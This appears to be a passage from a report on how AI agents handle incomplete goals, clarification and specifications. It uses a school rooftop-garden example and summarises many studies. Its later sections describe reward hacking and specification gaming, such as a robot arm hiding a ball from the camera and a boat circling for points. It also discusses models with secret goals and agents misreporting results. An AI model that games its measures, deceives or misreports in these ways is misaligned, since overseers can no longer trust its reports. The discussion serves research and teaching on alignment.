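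The zero in that row is partly a product of the test, since the agents had to obey rules that nobody had told them. They could do so only by guessing the rules, avoiding the forbidden material by chance, or asking. But users often leave out rules, and the agents seldom asked. In three of the four harnesses, they asked in about 9% to 11% of the incomplete runs on average, and in the fourth in about 27%. The estimate for missing constraints barely rises for the same reason. An agent that can see a way to finish has no obvious reason to stop, and is less likely to notice the problem than one that doesn't know what to produce.

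Guessing also uses extra tokens, even when nobody notices that it has failed. When context was ambiguous or missing, agents used about 67,000 more tokens per run than with complete instructions, an increase of over 60%. Huang and colleagues suggest that much of this went on finding and comparing possible data sources, which a line from the user could have made unnecessary.

Two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates of the five models when instructions were complete, but ranked fourth and fifth when instructions were incomplete. The second ranking calls for some caution, because a run that stopped to ask a sensible question counted as unfinished.

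A plan for a food system is closer to a long research report than to a folder permission. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied *deep research agents*, which search for documents over many steps and write a report from them. They first collected 203 pairs of queries from three junior researchers who had rewritten a question after seeing an agent's answer. In 176 pairs, the last version contained information missing from the first. The first versions most often lacked scope, such as a place or a period (45% of those 176 pairs), followed by precise technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

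The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks. They gave both versions of each question to three agents and had a language model score every report against the needs expressed in the complete question. Removing all three kinds of detail cut average scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Removing the scope or the technical terms lowered scores more than removing the preferences.

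One question was about a drug for stopping bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the team removed the mention of the operation, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. For some questions, the score did not drop. The agent's answer about a drug for moderate-to-severe eczema still got full marks after the team removed the words "moderate-to-severe", because it covered severe cases anyway.

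Citation accuracy did not fall significantly, so a reader who checked the footnotes of a misdirected report would find nothing unusual. A food report for a school with no heating and too much sun could be just as well sourced and still describe heated greenhouses in the Netherlands.

Wen and colleagues also sorted the agents' responses to the shortened questions. On the versions with the most detail removed, GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and the other two agents in 2% or fewer. Some of the remaining responses stated an assumption and went ahead. Between 48% and 93% showed no sign that anything was missing. The agents' search terms came less from the user's question and more from associations learned in training, as one would expect if a model fills gaps with its own idea of the typical user.

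### Goals that the user did not think to mention

Users sometimes leave out part of a goal because they misunderstand how the system will work. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, so they see no need to mention the card. The chatbot instead pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

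To study such cases, the researchers generated 500 problems in five simple domains from a planning competition, including one where a robot stacks blocks and another where vehicles explore a planet. Each problem had a full list of goals, such as "block 5 is on block 1". The model received only part of this list, along with the plan that the human expected the robot to follow, which rested on false beliefs about the starting situation. It then had to work out the complete list.

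None of the models asked a question unprompted, although the prompt called for an immediate answer. The researchers then told them to ask, had another model play the human and reply, and posed the original task again in the same words. The results were mixed. The share of correct lists from Google's Gemma-4-26B rose from 13% to 42% in the block-stacking domain, while the share from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B fell from 52% to 37% in the domain with the exploring vehicles.

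This may be because the replies led the models to add goals that the human did not have. Qwen did this in 11% of its answers when it asked no questions and in 36% when it asked some. The simulated human also sometimes gave away the whole list of goals or said things that were false, so the experiment doesn't show how well a real user's answers would have worked. It does show that a model can ask relevant questions and still do worse if it gets bad answers or handles them badly.

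Some of the questions used context well. When the human's plan included calibrating a camera, one model asked whether the human wanted a photograph. Similarly, if the kitchen manager attached a sketch of the roof with a rain barrel on it, a model could ask whether the manager was counting on rainwater, and then mention that the city gets very little rain.

### Training a model to ask

Telling a model to ask does not teach it when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested this with questions about financial tables. A typical ambiguous question was about a company's operating loss but didn't specify a year, though the table covered two. They let an untrained model with 7 billion parameters either answer or ask for clarification. It asked on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than asking at random.

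They then trained the same model by reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward. The first was for the quality of the final answer. The second gave the model 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question and deducted 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. The third measured how much the user's reply helped, by comparing the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigned to the correct answer with and without the reply.

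After training, the model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Its answers scored 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.48 for the version that had only a prompt. But most of its requests for clarification would still be unnecessary, because only about 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous. Out of 100 questions, it would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and about 22 of the 84 clear ones.

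Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, based the whole reward for a question on Bayes' rule. Stripped of an adjustment for the length of the goal's description, their reward is

reward = log P(goal | context, question, reply) − log P(goal | context)

where "goal" is the user's true goal, which the researchers know during training. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the model more confident in the true goal and zero if the model does not ask. Bayes' rule turns the same quantity into

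reward = log [ P(reply | goal, question, context) ÷ P(reply | question, context) ]

In this version, a question is informative, and gets a high reward, when users with this goal would give a reply that other users probably would not. "Do you want the food to taste good?" gets no reward because everybody says yes, while the answer to "Who will eat the food?" can distinguish the school from the household and the city official.

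Deng and colleagues used this reward to train a small model that asks questions on behalf of an agent. They tested it on 165 simulated customer service tasks, such as changing an order or a flight. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% when the small model asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate was 23.0%, slightly lower than with no questions.

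Asking questions raised success rates only modestly, partly because many failures had nothing to do with missing information. One of the five agents succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without questions and 17.8% with them. Even with the user's complete instructions, it succeeded on only 18% and failed the other 82%, so asking questions had already provided nearly all the benefit of full information.

The reward also does not depend on what is at stake. In the example with the 70% and 30% readings, the user's reply is as informative for the rented field as for the lettuce. A model trained only to gain information would tend to ask in both cases, although asking is worthwhile in only one.

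Some information would be valuable, but the user can't provide it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) worked with bug reports from which a program had removed some details. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write questions that avoided repetition, suited the bug, and asked for information that was likely to help and that the user could plausibly give. A separate coding agent then used the replies to try to fix 250 bugs.

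| Source of the questions | Faults repaired | Questions per fault |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| No questions, complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

By asking questions, the trained model recovered three-quarters of the performance lost to the missing details. It fixed three more of the 250 faults than GPT-5 did, which is too few to count as a difference in quality, but it needed about two fewer questions each time. More of its questions were about error messages and other signs of the failure, which seemed to help repairs most.

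The requirement that users be able to answer was essential. Without it in the training, the model asked 2.5 questions per fault and the agent repaired only 24.4% of faults, barely more than with no questions at all. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that people can answer questions about things they can see or do, such as "Which version are you using?", much more easily than questions about a program's inner workings. A kitchen manager could likewise send a photograph of the roof and last year's water bill, but probably could not say how many kilograms per square metre the roof can bear. The model should find out who would know, such as the building's engineer.

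Extra questions stop helping fairly soon. In the experiment on software faults, success levelled off as the agent asked more questions, and the user could answer a smaller share of them. When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions per task, average success rose from about 15% to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or declined. They suspect that extra questions fill the conversation with irrelevant material that distracts the agent.

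All of these training experiments used a language model in place of the user, with access to the full goal or the full report. Real people are less patient and less well informed, so further questions may start to do more harm than good earlier with them than with a model.

### Users who need to see a draft first

Asking works only if the user has an answer to give. The kitchen manager may have no view on fish tanks until a plan includes one, as the previous section explained, and many people discover what they want by seeing something they dislike. On this view, a model that asks ten questions before it starts would do better to produce a draft first.

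The query pairs that Wen and colleagues collected fit this objection, since the three researchers added scope, terms and preferences after reading an answer. The pairs don't show how common this is, because the study deliberately selected conversations in which people had rewritten their question. The researchers might also have been able to supply the details earlier if an agent had asked, for example, which country they meant.

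A model can respond to the objection by stating its assumptions and going ahead. The plan might begin with "I have assumed a flat roof, 200 lunches a day and a budget of $8,000". In the study of research agents, for three of the four types of shortened question, reports that stated assumptions lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of a gap. Agents probably stated assumptions when the question was especially unclear, and such questions are harder to answer well, so the result does not show that stating assumptions makes a report worse. The main reason to state an assumption is to let the user correct it, but the study scored the reports without giving a user that chance.

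The value of a stated assumption depends on that correction. Return to the two readings with probabilities of 70% and 30%, where the wrong one is worth −50. Suppose that reading the assumption costs the user 2, and that correcting a wrong one and waiting for a new plan costs 15. If the user always catches a wrong assumption, the expected value is

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (100 − 15) − 2 = 93.5

This beats the 90 from asking. If the user catches only half of the wrong assumptions, the value drops to about 73. To match asking, the user has to catch about 91% of them, which is a lot to expect of someone skimming a long plan, so the assumptions belong in a short list at the top. The method also suits an adviser better than an agent, because an agent that has already rented the field cannot undo it when the user objects.

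Showing alternatives helps most when the user has to make a trade-off they have never put into words. Few kitchen managers could say how much they would pay to avoid a kilogram of carbon dioxide, but most could choose between three menus with prices and emissions attached, such as the cheapest, mixed and greenest diets from the previous section. Their choice shows roughly what they would pay. But the model decides what goes on the list. If it offers three kinds of greenhouse, a manager who would have been happiest with a contract with a local farm may never think of that option. Alternatives also take longer to read than a question, and each has to be detailed enough to show the difference that matters.

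None of the experiments compares these three methods on the same requests with real users, so how best to combine them is a matter of judgement. For the food request, a sensible model might first ask who will eat the food and where the system will go, because the answers would change the whole design. It could then state its assumptions about budget and labour, and sketch two or three designs in a paragraph each before working one out in full. If all the sketches were wrong, the manager would lose only a few minutes. An agent with a bank account should ask again before it places the first large order, even if it is fairly sure of the answer.

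## Writing the goal so that success can be tested

After the kitchen manager has answered the model's questions, the goal is spread across a conversation. A *specification* is a single written statement of the goal, the limits and the tests of success. The manager can correct it before anyone spends money, and can compare the finished greenhouse with it afterwards.

Software engineers call this work requirements engineering. Axel van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001) surveys one of its methods, which begins with goals.

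### Asking why and how

The method relies on two questions. Asking *why* someone wants a thing reveals its purpose, and asking *how* it could come about reveals its parts. Van Lamsweerde's main example is a train control system. The designers started with a rule that each train must keep a certain distance from the one in front. Asking why revealed that the purpose was to prevent collisions.

Asking how a goal will be achieved can reveal conditions that nobody mentioned. In one example, the goal was for a train to move to the next block of track. The first two conditions were that the signal there turns to "go" and that the train advances when it does. Writing these out in logic exposed a third condition, that the train stays where it is until the signal changes.

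Engineers keep asking how to achieve the goal until each part can be assigned to one person, device or program. The parts that the new software handles become *requirements*, and the rest become *assumptions*, because the software cannot enforce them. If an agent runs the school's pumps, keeping the water moving is a requirement and a volunteer cleaning the filter is an assumption.

The parts are complete when

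requirements + assumptions + facts about the setting ⇒ goal

and the three items on the left do not contradict one another. Nobody will prove this formally for a school greenhouse, but the manager can still ask the question. If the pumps run, the volunteer turns up and the lettuce grows, will 200 pupils eat salad? They won't unless somebody washes it, so the plan needs another part.

### The food request, rewritten

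The model asks why the manager wants a food production system, and the manager replies that school lunches contain too few fresh vegetables. If the model asked why again, the answer would be the pupils' health, which a football pitch might improve just as well. The manager wants help with lunches, so the purpose is to get more fresh vegetables into them.

Next, the model works out how a roof could improve the lunches. Somebody has to grow the salad, keep it safe, get it to the kitchen and serve it, and the pupils have to eat it. Each step needs a test. The kitchen can weigh the harvest, a laboratory can check the water and leaves, and staff can weigh what the pupils leave on their plates.

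Here is the result. Every number in it is an illustrative choice.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pupils eat more fresh vegetables at lunch. |
| Place | The school's flat roof in a dry city, with 60 m² of usable space. An engineer must confirm the load it can bear. |
| People served | 200 pupils, each with 50 g of salad leaves on two days a week in term time. |
| Cost ceiling | $8,000 to build and $1,500 a year to run. |
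| Environmental limits | At most 600 litres of mains water a week. Emissions per kilogram no higher than those of the salad the kitchen buys now, counting equipment, fertiliser, seedlings, electricity and transport. |
| Things to protect | People on and below the roof, pupils with allergies, and the neighbours' light and water. |
| Assumptions | The beds yield 0.5 kg of leaves per square metre a week. Volunteers give five hours a week. |
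| Tests of success | From the tenth week, the kitchen receives at least 20 kg a week in term time. Laboratory results meet legal limits. Bills and meter readings stay under the ceilings. Pupils eat at least three-quarters of the salad served. |

The 20 kg comes from 200 pupils × 0.05 kg × 2 days. At the assumed yield, growing that much takes 40 m² of beds, which fit on the roof. Emissions per kilogram are a fair measure here because the school is replacing one batch of salad with another, which avoids the problems of comparing chicken with tomatoes.

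Van Lamsweerde also separates goals that a system must *achieve* at some point from conditions it must *maintain* throughout, and the two need different tests. One inspection can confirm that the builders have finished the greenhouse, but the water limit applies every week, so somebody has to keep reading the meter.

First drafts of a specification tend to be too ideal, so he recommends searching for *obstacles*, events that would prevent a goal from being met. The summer holiday is one, because the plants keep growing while nobody is eating lunch. The engineer can prevent an obstacle, reduce its effects or weaken the goal, as the words "in term time" do.

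### Translating the goal into a formal language

A person has to interpret the table above. A formal language removes that step by expressing the goal in symbols that a program can check. Many planning programs use PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL *domain* file lists the kinds of objects and the possible actions, and a *problem* file describes the starting situation and the goal. For two beds on the roof, the goal might be

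```
(:goal (and (planted bed1 lettuce)
            (planted bed2 spinach)
            (<= (money-spent) 8000)))
```

This goal is met when both beds contain the right plants and the school has spent no more than $8,000. Few kitchen managers could write it, so researchers have tried using language models to translate goals from plain words.

Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*. They gave it a description of a set of blocks or a household scene, usually one worked example, and an instruction in English. The table shows some of the results.

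| Instruction | Correct goals |
|---|---|
| Build stacks of blocks, with each block's position stated | 99% |
| Set the table for two | 100% |
| Put the keychain in the box with two books | 96% |
| Put the keychain in the box with three books | 74% |
| Put the keychain on the sofa that has a certain book on it, inside two nested boxes | 53% |
| Sort the blocks into stacks of a single colour | 19% |

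The model was good at supplying common-sense details. "Set the table for two" doesn't mention plates or cups, but the model added them in all 20 trials. It did much worse when it had to count or work out where things were. The food specification requires both skills because it contains portions, areas and ceilings.

GPT-3.5 also tended to treat instructions as if they could be carried out. When the researchers asked for two oranges on the table in a scene without oranges, it added two oranges to the problem. A translator that does this could give the school's roof a water tap it doesn't have.

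Newer models do better on such goals. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models released in 2025 on 90 informal goals, half of which the given domain could not express. The models handled 92% to 96% correctly, but each still wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible ones. An earlier prompt that did not list reasons why a goal might be inexpressible had caused many more of these errors. The task was fairly narrow because the models translated only the goal.

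Translating the whole problem is harder. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 mini wrote problem files containing the objects, the starting situation, the goal and the quantity to minimise. Software checked that each file was well formed and that a planner could solve it, and a second call to the model judged whether it matched the English description. On problems involving time or quantities, 73% of the files passed every check in the better of two set-ups, but only 7% matched the reference version.

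Some of the other files may also have been right, because a problem can have several correct encodings. But the checks were weak evidence that a file had the right meaning. When the researchers inspected 24 outputs by hand, the judge model's verdicts agreed with theirs on 13, about the rate expected by chance. Trials with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern of high acceptance and less reliable matching.

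The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this is difficult to fix because a program can confirm that a translation has the right meaning only by comparing it with a correct formal version. Nobody has one for a new project, and having one would make the translation unnecessary.

The manager can still check what the formal goal means through examples, without reading any PDDL. The model could describe a week in which the roof produces 14 kg during a heatwave, ask whether that counts as a failure, and compare the answer with what the formal goal implies.

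### When a measure becomes a target

Any fault in the tests remains even if the translation is perfect. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, most ordinary ways to lower the electricity bill for growing salad also lower total emissions, so the bill is a reasonable proxy. But a planner that searches for anything that lowers the bill will also find plans that don't lower emissions.

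Suppose an earlier draft of the specification limited emissions to 0.5 kg of CO₂e per kilogram of salad, counting only what happens on the roof. The table compares two plans using invented figures.

| Emissions per kg of salad (kg CO₂e) | Grow from seed on the roof | Buy half-grown plants from a heated nursery |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| At the nursery | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 0.8 | 1.7 |

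The nursery plan passes and the other fails, even though the nursery plan causes about twice the emissions. The model could have proposed the nursery plan simply because it met the limit as written, without intending to cheat.

The final specification closes this gap by counting seedlings, but it has others. The kitchen could meet the target that pupils eat three-quarters of the salad served by serving it only to those who ask for it. Adding a test that 200 portions leave the counter would help, because the same trick cannot pass both tests. Somebody should also compare the chosen plan with the stated purpose, especially if the model generated many plans and picked the one with the best numbers.

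### Hard limits and weighted scores

A plan either meets a hard limit or fails it. A weighted score, like the one that combined the cost and emissions of diets earlier, lets a gain in one respect make up for a loss in another. Suppose the model proposes three designs for the roof, again with invented figures, and scores them by

score = $300 × weekly kilograms − building cost − $1 × weekly litres

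| Design | Building cost | Weekly harvest | Weekly mains water | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil beds | $4,000 | 14 kg | 900 litres | −700 |
| Beds with recycled water | $7,800 | 24 kg | 400 litres | −1,000 |
| Larger beds with recycled water | $8,300 | 30 kg | 600 litres | 100 |

The largest design scores highest but costs $300 more than the $8,000 limit. If the school's grant pays $8,000 and there is no other money, the school cannot build that design. If the manager picked $8,000 as a round number, keeping to the limit means giving up 6 kg of salad a week to save a small sum.

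The score has a different weakness. It ranks the soil beds above the smaller design with recycled water because their low price makes up for using too much water and producing too little food. A school may accept less lettuce to save money, but it would not accept a greater chance of poisoning someone to get a cheaper pump.

It makes sense to set hard limits for safety, legality and harm to people who have not agreed to it, and to score the plans that meet them. The limits must also be achievable. No design can reduce the chance of illness to zero, so the specification instead requires laboratory results within legal limits.

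### "Good enough" and "as much as possible"

The largest design wins partly because the score counts salad that the pupils do not need. They need 20 kg a week, so most of the extra 10 kg might be thrown away. If the score counts only the first 20 kg, the soil beds win, with a harvest of 14 kg. The manager wanted a minimum, but the score does not set one.

Requirements engineers use *satisficing* to mean meeting a goal within acceptable limits instead of perfectly. Van Lamsweerde applies it to *soft goals*, such as low cost, which have no clear point of success. A target of "at least 20 kg a week" lets the school stop expanding at that point and spend any spare money on a second pump. A planner told to grow "as much salad as possible" would have no such stopping point, so it would fill the whole roof and use the entire water allowance, and it would have more reason to exploit any fault in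 the measurement.

"Good enough" targets also need care. A design expected to produce exactly 20 kg a week would fall short in roughly half of all weeks, so a plan needs a margin, such as the one in the 24 kg design. An agent told to make *as sure as possible* of 20 kg also has an open-ended target, because it can keep buying spare pumps until it reaches the cost ceiling. A reasonable rule for the school is to choose the cheapest plan that meets every minimum and every hard limit with some margin.

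### When no plan meets every limit

Each new limit rules out more plans, and eventually none may remain. If the manager asked for salad on five days a week, the kitchen would need 50 kg, which takes 100 m² of beds, but the roof has only 60 m². The model should report this and show which limits conflict. It should not drop a limit without saying so or, like GPT-3.5 with the oranges, make up the missing 40 m².

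Some goals conflict only in certain conditions, and van Lamsweerde calls these conflicts *divergences*. The roof can produce 20 kg of salad on 600 litres of water in a normal week, but perhaps not in a heatwave. A specification can settle this in advance by ranking the goals. If the water limit comes first, the harvest falls in hot weeks and the kitchen buys the rest of its salad.

Priorities cover only the conflicts that somebody foresaw. For the others, the model can reason from the stated purpose. Suppose a disease kills the lettuce in October, and the specification doesn't mention disease. An agent that looked only at the weekly target might buy lettuce and record it as part of the harvest. An agent that also considered the purpose could buy vegetables for the pupils, report the loss and replant.

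An agent can also go wrong by letting the purpose override everything else. Taking chips off the menu might get pupils to eat more vegetables, but the manager didn't ask the agent to do that. The agent should use the purpose to choose among actions that the limits and its permissions already allow.

### Whether more detail helps

Most experiments on specification detail involve software, because researchers can run a program against hundreds of tests in minutes. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) asked 72 people with training in requirements engineering to write a small program with GPT-4o's help. One group started straight away. A second group first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and assumptions. The third filled in a longer template that also asked for conditions that must always hold,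 things the program must not do, unusual cases and rules for breaking ties.

The researchers ran each program through 33 tests the participants had not seen. On average, programs failed 21.5 tests without a specification, 19.7 with the short template and 11.4 with the long one. The short template's extra structure made little difference, while the long one's specific obligations nearly halved the failures. The difference between the groups was clear in a simple comparison but not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that corrected for multiple comparisons. Even with the long template, only one of 24 programs passed every test.

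The participants also predicted their programs' pass rates. Those without a specification overestimated by about 23 percentage points, while those with the long template underestimated by about 22, which is the safer error. A manager who has listed everything that could go wrong on the roof may likewise be less easily convinced by a neat plan.

Detail matters even more when several agents share the work. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, removed information in stages from 51 programming tasks. A single agent's average pass rate fell from 89% to 56%. When two agents each wrote half of the program without seeing the other's work, the rate fell from 58% to 25%. Chacón Sartori had deliberately told the two agents to store data in incompatible ways, so the size of the gap depends on that design. Giving the full specification to a third agent that merged the two halves brought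 the rate back to 89%. On the roof, an agent that orders pipes and another that orders pumps would both need to know the pipe diameter.

However, a longer list of instructions is harder to follow. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks, such as giving travel advice. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and a smaller model, Llama 3.3, met 79.7%. A few requirements conflicted, but models also got worse at meeting many that had no obvious conflict. Current models can probably follow longer lists, though the test has not been repeated on them for this report.

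Some of that detail was also unnecessary, because in 41% of cases the models met a requirement almost every time without being told about it. They were good at guessing format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but bad at guessing those that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. When Yang and colleagues used a search program to choose which requirements to include, the prompts became over 40% shorter and accuracy rose by about 4%.

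These results are consistent if the kind of detail matters more than the amount. The manager should mention the heatwave, the allergies and the neighbours' water, because agents in AM-Bench broke the constraints they hadn't been told about. The manager doesn't need to ask for a plan with headings.

It is harder to judge how much to say about method. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found that programmers often put technical details in their specifications. These details may help an agent, but they go out of date as the project changes. The programmers also reported spending more time on planning and review. If a specification gives the flow of water the beds need instead of naming a model of pump, it won't need rewriting when the shop stops selling that model.

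*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends describing what a system should do, not how, in fewer than 1,500 words. It also suggests looking for gaps in a specification by building two programs from it independently and checking whether they behave alike. This is advice, not an experimental result, but the manager could easily try it by giving the food specification to two models. If one designs a heated greenhouse and the other an open bed under shade cloth, the manager can decide whether the difference matters and add a line to the specification if it does.

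## Whether understanding a request is enough to pursue it as intended

A specification helps only if the model acts on it. Some writers expect that models will, and that even a one-sentence request can be enough, because a model trained on human text already knows what people mean by such sentences.

1. *Comprehension.* A model trained on human text grasps the ordinary meaning of a request, including limits the user did not state.
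2. *Steering.* That meaning is what guides the model's planning.
3. *Search.* When the model searches hard for the best way to satisfy that meaning, the plan it finds stays within what the user intended.

If all three are true, plain words are enough to set a goal. In the school roof example, the model would know that a salad scheme must not take the neighbours' water, it would reject plans that do, and it would still reject them after comparing thousands of designs to find the cheapest. Not all the writers below defend the whole argument, and one explicitly stops short of it.

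### The case for plain words

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They write about *language agents*, programs that repeatedly call a language model and keep the agent's goals, beliefs and plans in files as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that researchers built in 2023. Each resident's program records in sentences what the resident sees, asks the model which memories matter, and has it write a plan for the next day. One resident woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading people to vote for him.

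Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare language agents with agents that learn from a reward function. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and did not finish the race. A language agent could instead be given the instruction "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" or "Try to win the race". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it would have no reason to flip the brick or circle the lagoon, because a model like GPT-4 knows that these are bad ways to follow the instruction.

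They apply the same reasoning to agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys in a place with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a place with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys it could not use. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, but nothing in its training established whether the colour or the shape mattered. A user can tell a language agent what the keys are for, or that only the shape matters.

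Users can also add limits in words, such as "Do not harm humans", and read the agent's files to see what it plans to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this matters well beyond the Lego example. They start from another philosopher's estimate that, if someone built artificial general intelligence, there would be a 10% chance of people losing control of it with catastrophic results. In two worked examples, language agents reduce that chance to 1.9% and 0.05%. Both figures depend on reductions that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed for illustration, so they reflect the philosophers' confidence rather than a measurement.

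In the post *Natural language alignment*, Anthis likewise expects a short command to draw on what the model learned in training. Anthis points out that every approach to alignment needs a source of information. Researchers who study a network's inner workings get it by probing the network, and those who work on theory get it from new theorems. Anthis deliberately leaves the word "safe" vague so that the model can work out the details, perhaps by repeatedly redrafting and improving its own principles. That may work for general principles, but a model can't determine by reasoning alone how much weight the school's roof can bear.

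In 2017, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, called a scene from the film *Fantasia* "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Barnett, responding to MIRI researchers in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), writes that GPT-4 generally does what he intends rather than what he literally asked, and that he does not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

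Barnett adds that GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and that it gives its judgments in text anyone can read. This is more useful than understanding alone, since a system that understood people's values might still lie about them or say nothing. A developer could ask such a model to judge the likely outcome of a farm plan before anyone carried it out. Barnett says he is not arguing that GPT-4 cares about human values, so his evidence supports comprehension much more than steering.

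### What people write about a thing, and the thing

Training on text rewards a model for predicting what people write about the world, which is usually but not always true. For example, gravel at the bottom of a pot doesn't improve drainage, because water tends to stay in the fine soil above, but gardeners have long recommended it. A model that has learned this advice will predict the next line of a hobbyist's article better than one that has learned only the soil physics.

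The objection applies to values as well. A model could learn to predict whether people would write that a lunch scheme is fair, rather than whether it is fair. More computing power might make the problem worse, because with enough of it, the best way to predict the text would be to model the writers in detail, including their mistakes and their wish to look good. The model could then predict the text without a concept of fairness like the one people use.

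There are several replies. A model has to predict what soil scientists write, so it needs to know the physics too, and a well-worded request can draw on that knowledge. Existing models are far from powerful enough to simulate their writers in full, so simple concepts that resemble human ones are still useful to them. Developers can also test a model on cases where the usual description of a thing doesn't match the thing itself.

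These replies work better for the meaning of a request than for facts about the world. People determine what "cheap" means by how they use the word, so a huge collection of their writing is nearly ideal evidence of its meaning. That collection is weaker evidence about drainage, so a model could understand the food request perfectly and still make the mistake of putting gravel in the pots.

A model can also interpret subjective language differently from the person using it. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) examined how models change their output when a prompt contains a subjective phrase, such as a request for an "enthusiastic" blog post, and found cases where the change differed from what people expect. "Cheap" and "green" are subjective too, so a model might define both words correctly and still alter its plan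 in ways the manager would not expect.

Misreadings that surface only in unusual situations are the hardest to find. If a model misreads the manager's goal in a situation that comes up in one week out of 500, there is a 92% chance that the situation won't come up during a trial of 40 school weeks. The school could correct the model whenever a misreading turned up, which is sensible if the misreading wastes a tray of lettuce but not if it causes an outbreak of food poisoning.

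### Knowing a goal and having it

A salesperson can know exactly which pump a customer needs and still sell them a more expensive one. The steering premise assumes that a model that understands a request will also pursue it as intended.

Many people who worry about advanced AI have always expected it to understand its users. The forum post *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on an AI that has the final goal of making people happy and achieves it by reducing them to a drugged, endlessly repeating mental episode. Bostrom accepts that the AI may know its programmers did not mean this, but says it would care about what they meant "only instrumentally", that is, only as far as this served its goal. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, makes a similar point about people, who know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives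 anyway.

In the best-known story on the subject, from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a man's mother is trapped in a burning building. He has a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever outcome he specifies more likely. It does not understand English. He holds up her photograph so the device can identify her, and he defines success as her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far into the air. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes everything the person values.

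Readers have since taken the story to predict that machines would not understand human values, and have treated GPT-4 as a refutation. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note rejecting this reading. He wrote that the story, which is not about an AI, illustrates how much information it takes to describe what people value, and therefore how much an AI's goals would have to contain. A model that can predict people's values has that information somewhere, but its goals may not include it.

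On that reading, a good answer from GPT-4 about the burning building doesn't settle the dispute, but it does show that part of the work has become easier. The man in the story could describe what he wanted only as a distance, while a user today can describe it in words that the model understands. Developers still have to make sure that the model acts according to those words.

#### Why a written goal might not be in charge

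Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an advanced model with secret goals inside a language agent whose job is to organise a Valentine's Day party. They think the model would struggle to pursue those goals. Nobody tells it that its answers control an agent, they argue, so it has no reason to mislead. It also keeps no memory between calls except what it writes in the agent's files, which people can read.

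OpenAI and Anthropic now write guidance for their models about how to behave as agents, and an agent's prompt normally lists the tools it can use, so the claim that nobody tells the model these things is out of date. The argument about memory is stronger, since a scheme that runs for months needs somewhere to store its progress.

But a model can pursue a goal badly without scheming. Suppose training has left it with a slight preference for plans that read well over plans that work. That preference is in the weights, so it affects every call. The model doesn't have to remember or hide anything. The manager could read every file and find only the correct goal and a series of well-written plans.

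Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give examples of training that produced such tendencies. An agent trained on human approval to grasp a ball instead learned to hold its arm between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to have succeeded. InstructGPT, trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, also explained how to steal without getting caught. Reward-based training has shaped the model that reads a language agent's files, even though the files themselves need not contain a reward function.

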